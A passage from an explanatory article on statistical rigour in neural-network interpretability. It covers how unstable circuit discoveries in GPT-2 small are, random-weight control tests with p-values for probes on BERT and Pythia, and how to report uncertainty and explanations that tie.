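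In another experiment, the researchers altered the input by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise. Overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2, so testing only one noise level could make a circuit seem more or less stable than it is.

Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 connections, only 464 appeared in any circuit. The most frequent, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but only 94 connections appeared in at least 30%. The circuits therefore overlapped much more in the connections they left out than in those they included. The researchers acknowledge that the circuits may still share a stable core, which their index could obscure because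 it gives every connection the same weight.

Unstable results don't prove that several explanations are equally good, since more prompts or better estimates might reduce the variation. Results can also be stable when the explanation isn't unique. For example, in the network where A and B both copy the input, a search that always tries A first would return {A} every time.

### The same analysis on a random network

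In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for neural networks, in which researchers repeat the whole analysis on copies with random weights. If B random copies are tested, the p-value is

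p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If seven of 100 random copies do as well, p is 8/101 ≈ 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 20 copies, p can fall below that threshold, since its lowest possible value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

The paper applies the test to probes, which involve no intervention. Probes on every layer of BERT identified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the same layers in the random copies. According to the paper, the other layers may still hold this information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random processing.

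A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160M. The token embeddings already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the signal passed through randomised layers. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had improved on what the embeddings provided.

Interventions can have the same problem as importance scores, which these experiments don't test. Méloux and colleagues also found that explanations of untrained toy networks could meet the usual criteria, and Makelov and colleagues could change GPT-2's answers with a direction in an MLP with randomised weights. Vig and colleagues' method passes the check, because the gender bias it measured in GPT-2 small almost disappeared in a copy with random weights.

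The untrained-network control tests whether finding a circuit is evidence that the network learned a mechanism for the task. A circuit found in an untrained network may still correctly reproduce what that network computes.

### Reporting the uncertainty

For an importance score, a researcher can resample the prompts, recalculate the score each time, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. For a circuit, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling it stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their resampling experiment, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets that minimum, with every search finding the same circuit.

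Random baselines should match the claim being tested. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, while randomising one block tests that block's contribution. Some controls take little compute, such as rotating a layer's activations at random, which needs at most one run of the network.

Researchers should also test a circuit on inputs they didn't use to find it, because a search picks the connections that score highest on its own prompts, and some of those will score well by luck. They should also describe the test precisely. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a post from 2024, identifies six ways ablation experiments often vary. It reports that the published circuits for the name task and the Python docstring task reproduced the model much less well under a more precise method.

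### Whether there has to be one explanation

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view in their study of toy networks. On this view, an explanation may be good enough if it lets us predict and control what a network does, so two circuits that meet this standard would both be useful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that different purposes call for different explanations. It also holds that which explanations fit best is a matter of fact once researchers have fixed the question, the kind of explanation they will accept and the measure of error. If several fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the network where A and B both copy the input, researchers would report that either route is sufficient.

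Tied scores are not enough to show that a network runs one particular algorithm, because the evidence has to rule out the alternatives. Those who only want a useful explanation can accept ties, but sets that tie on one test may not tie on another. For example, {A} and {B} both reproduce the output on ordinary inputs. But someone who relied on {A} alone would expect switching off A to change the output from 1 to 0, and in the full network it stays at 1.
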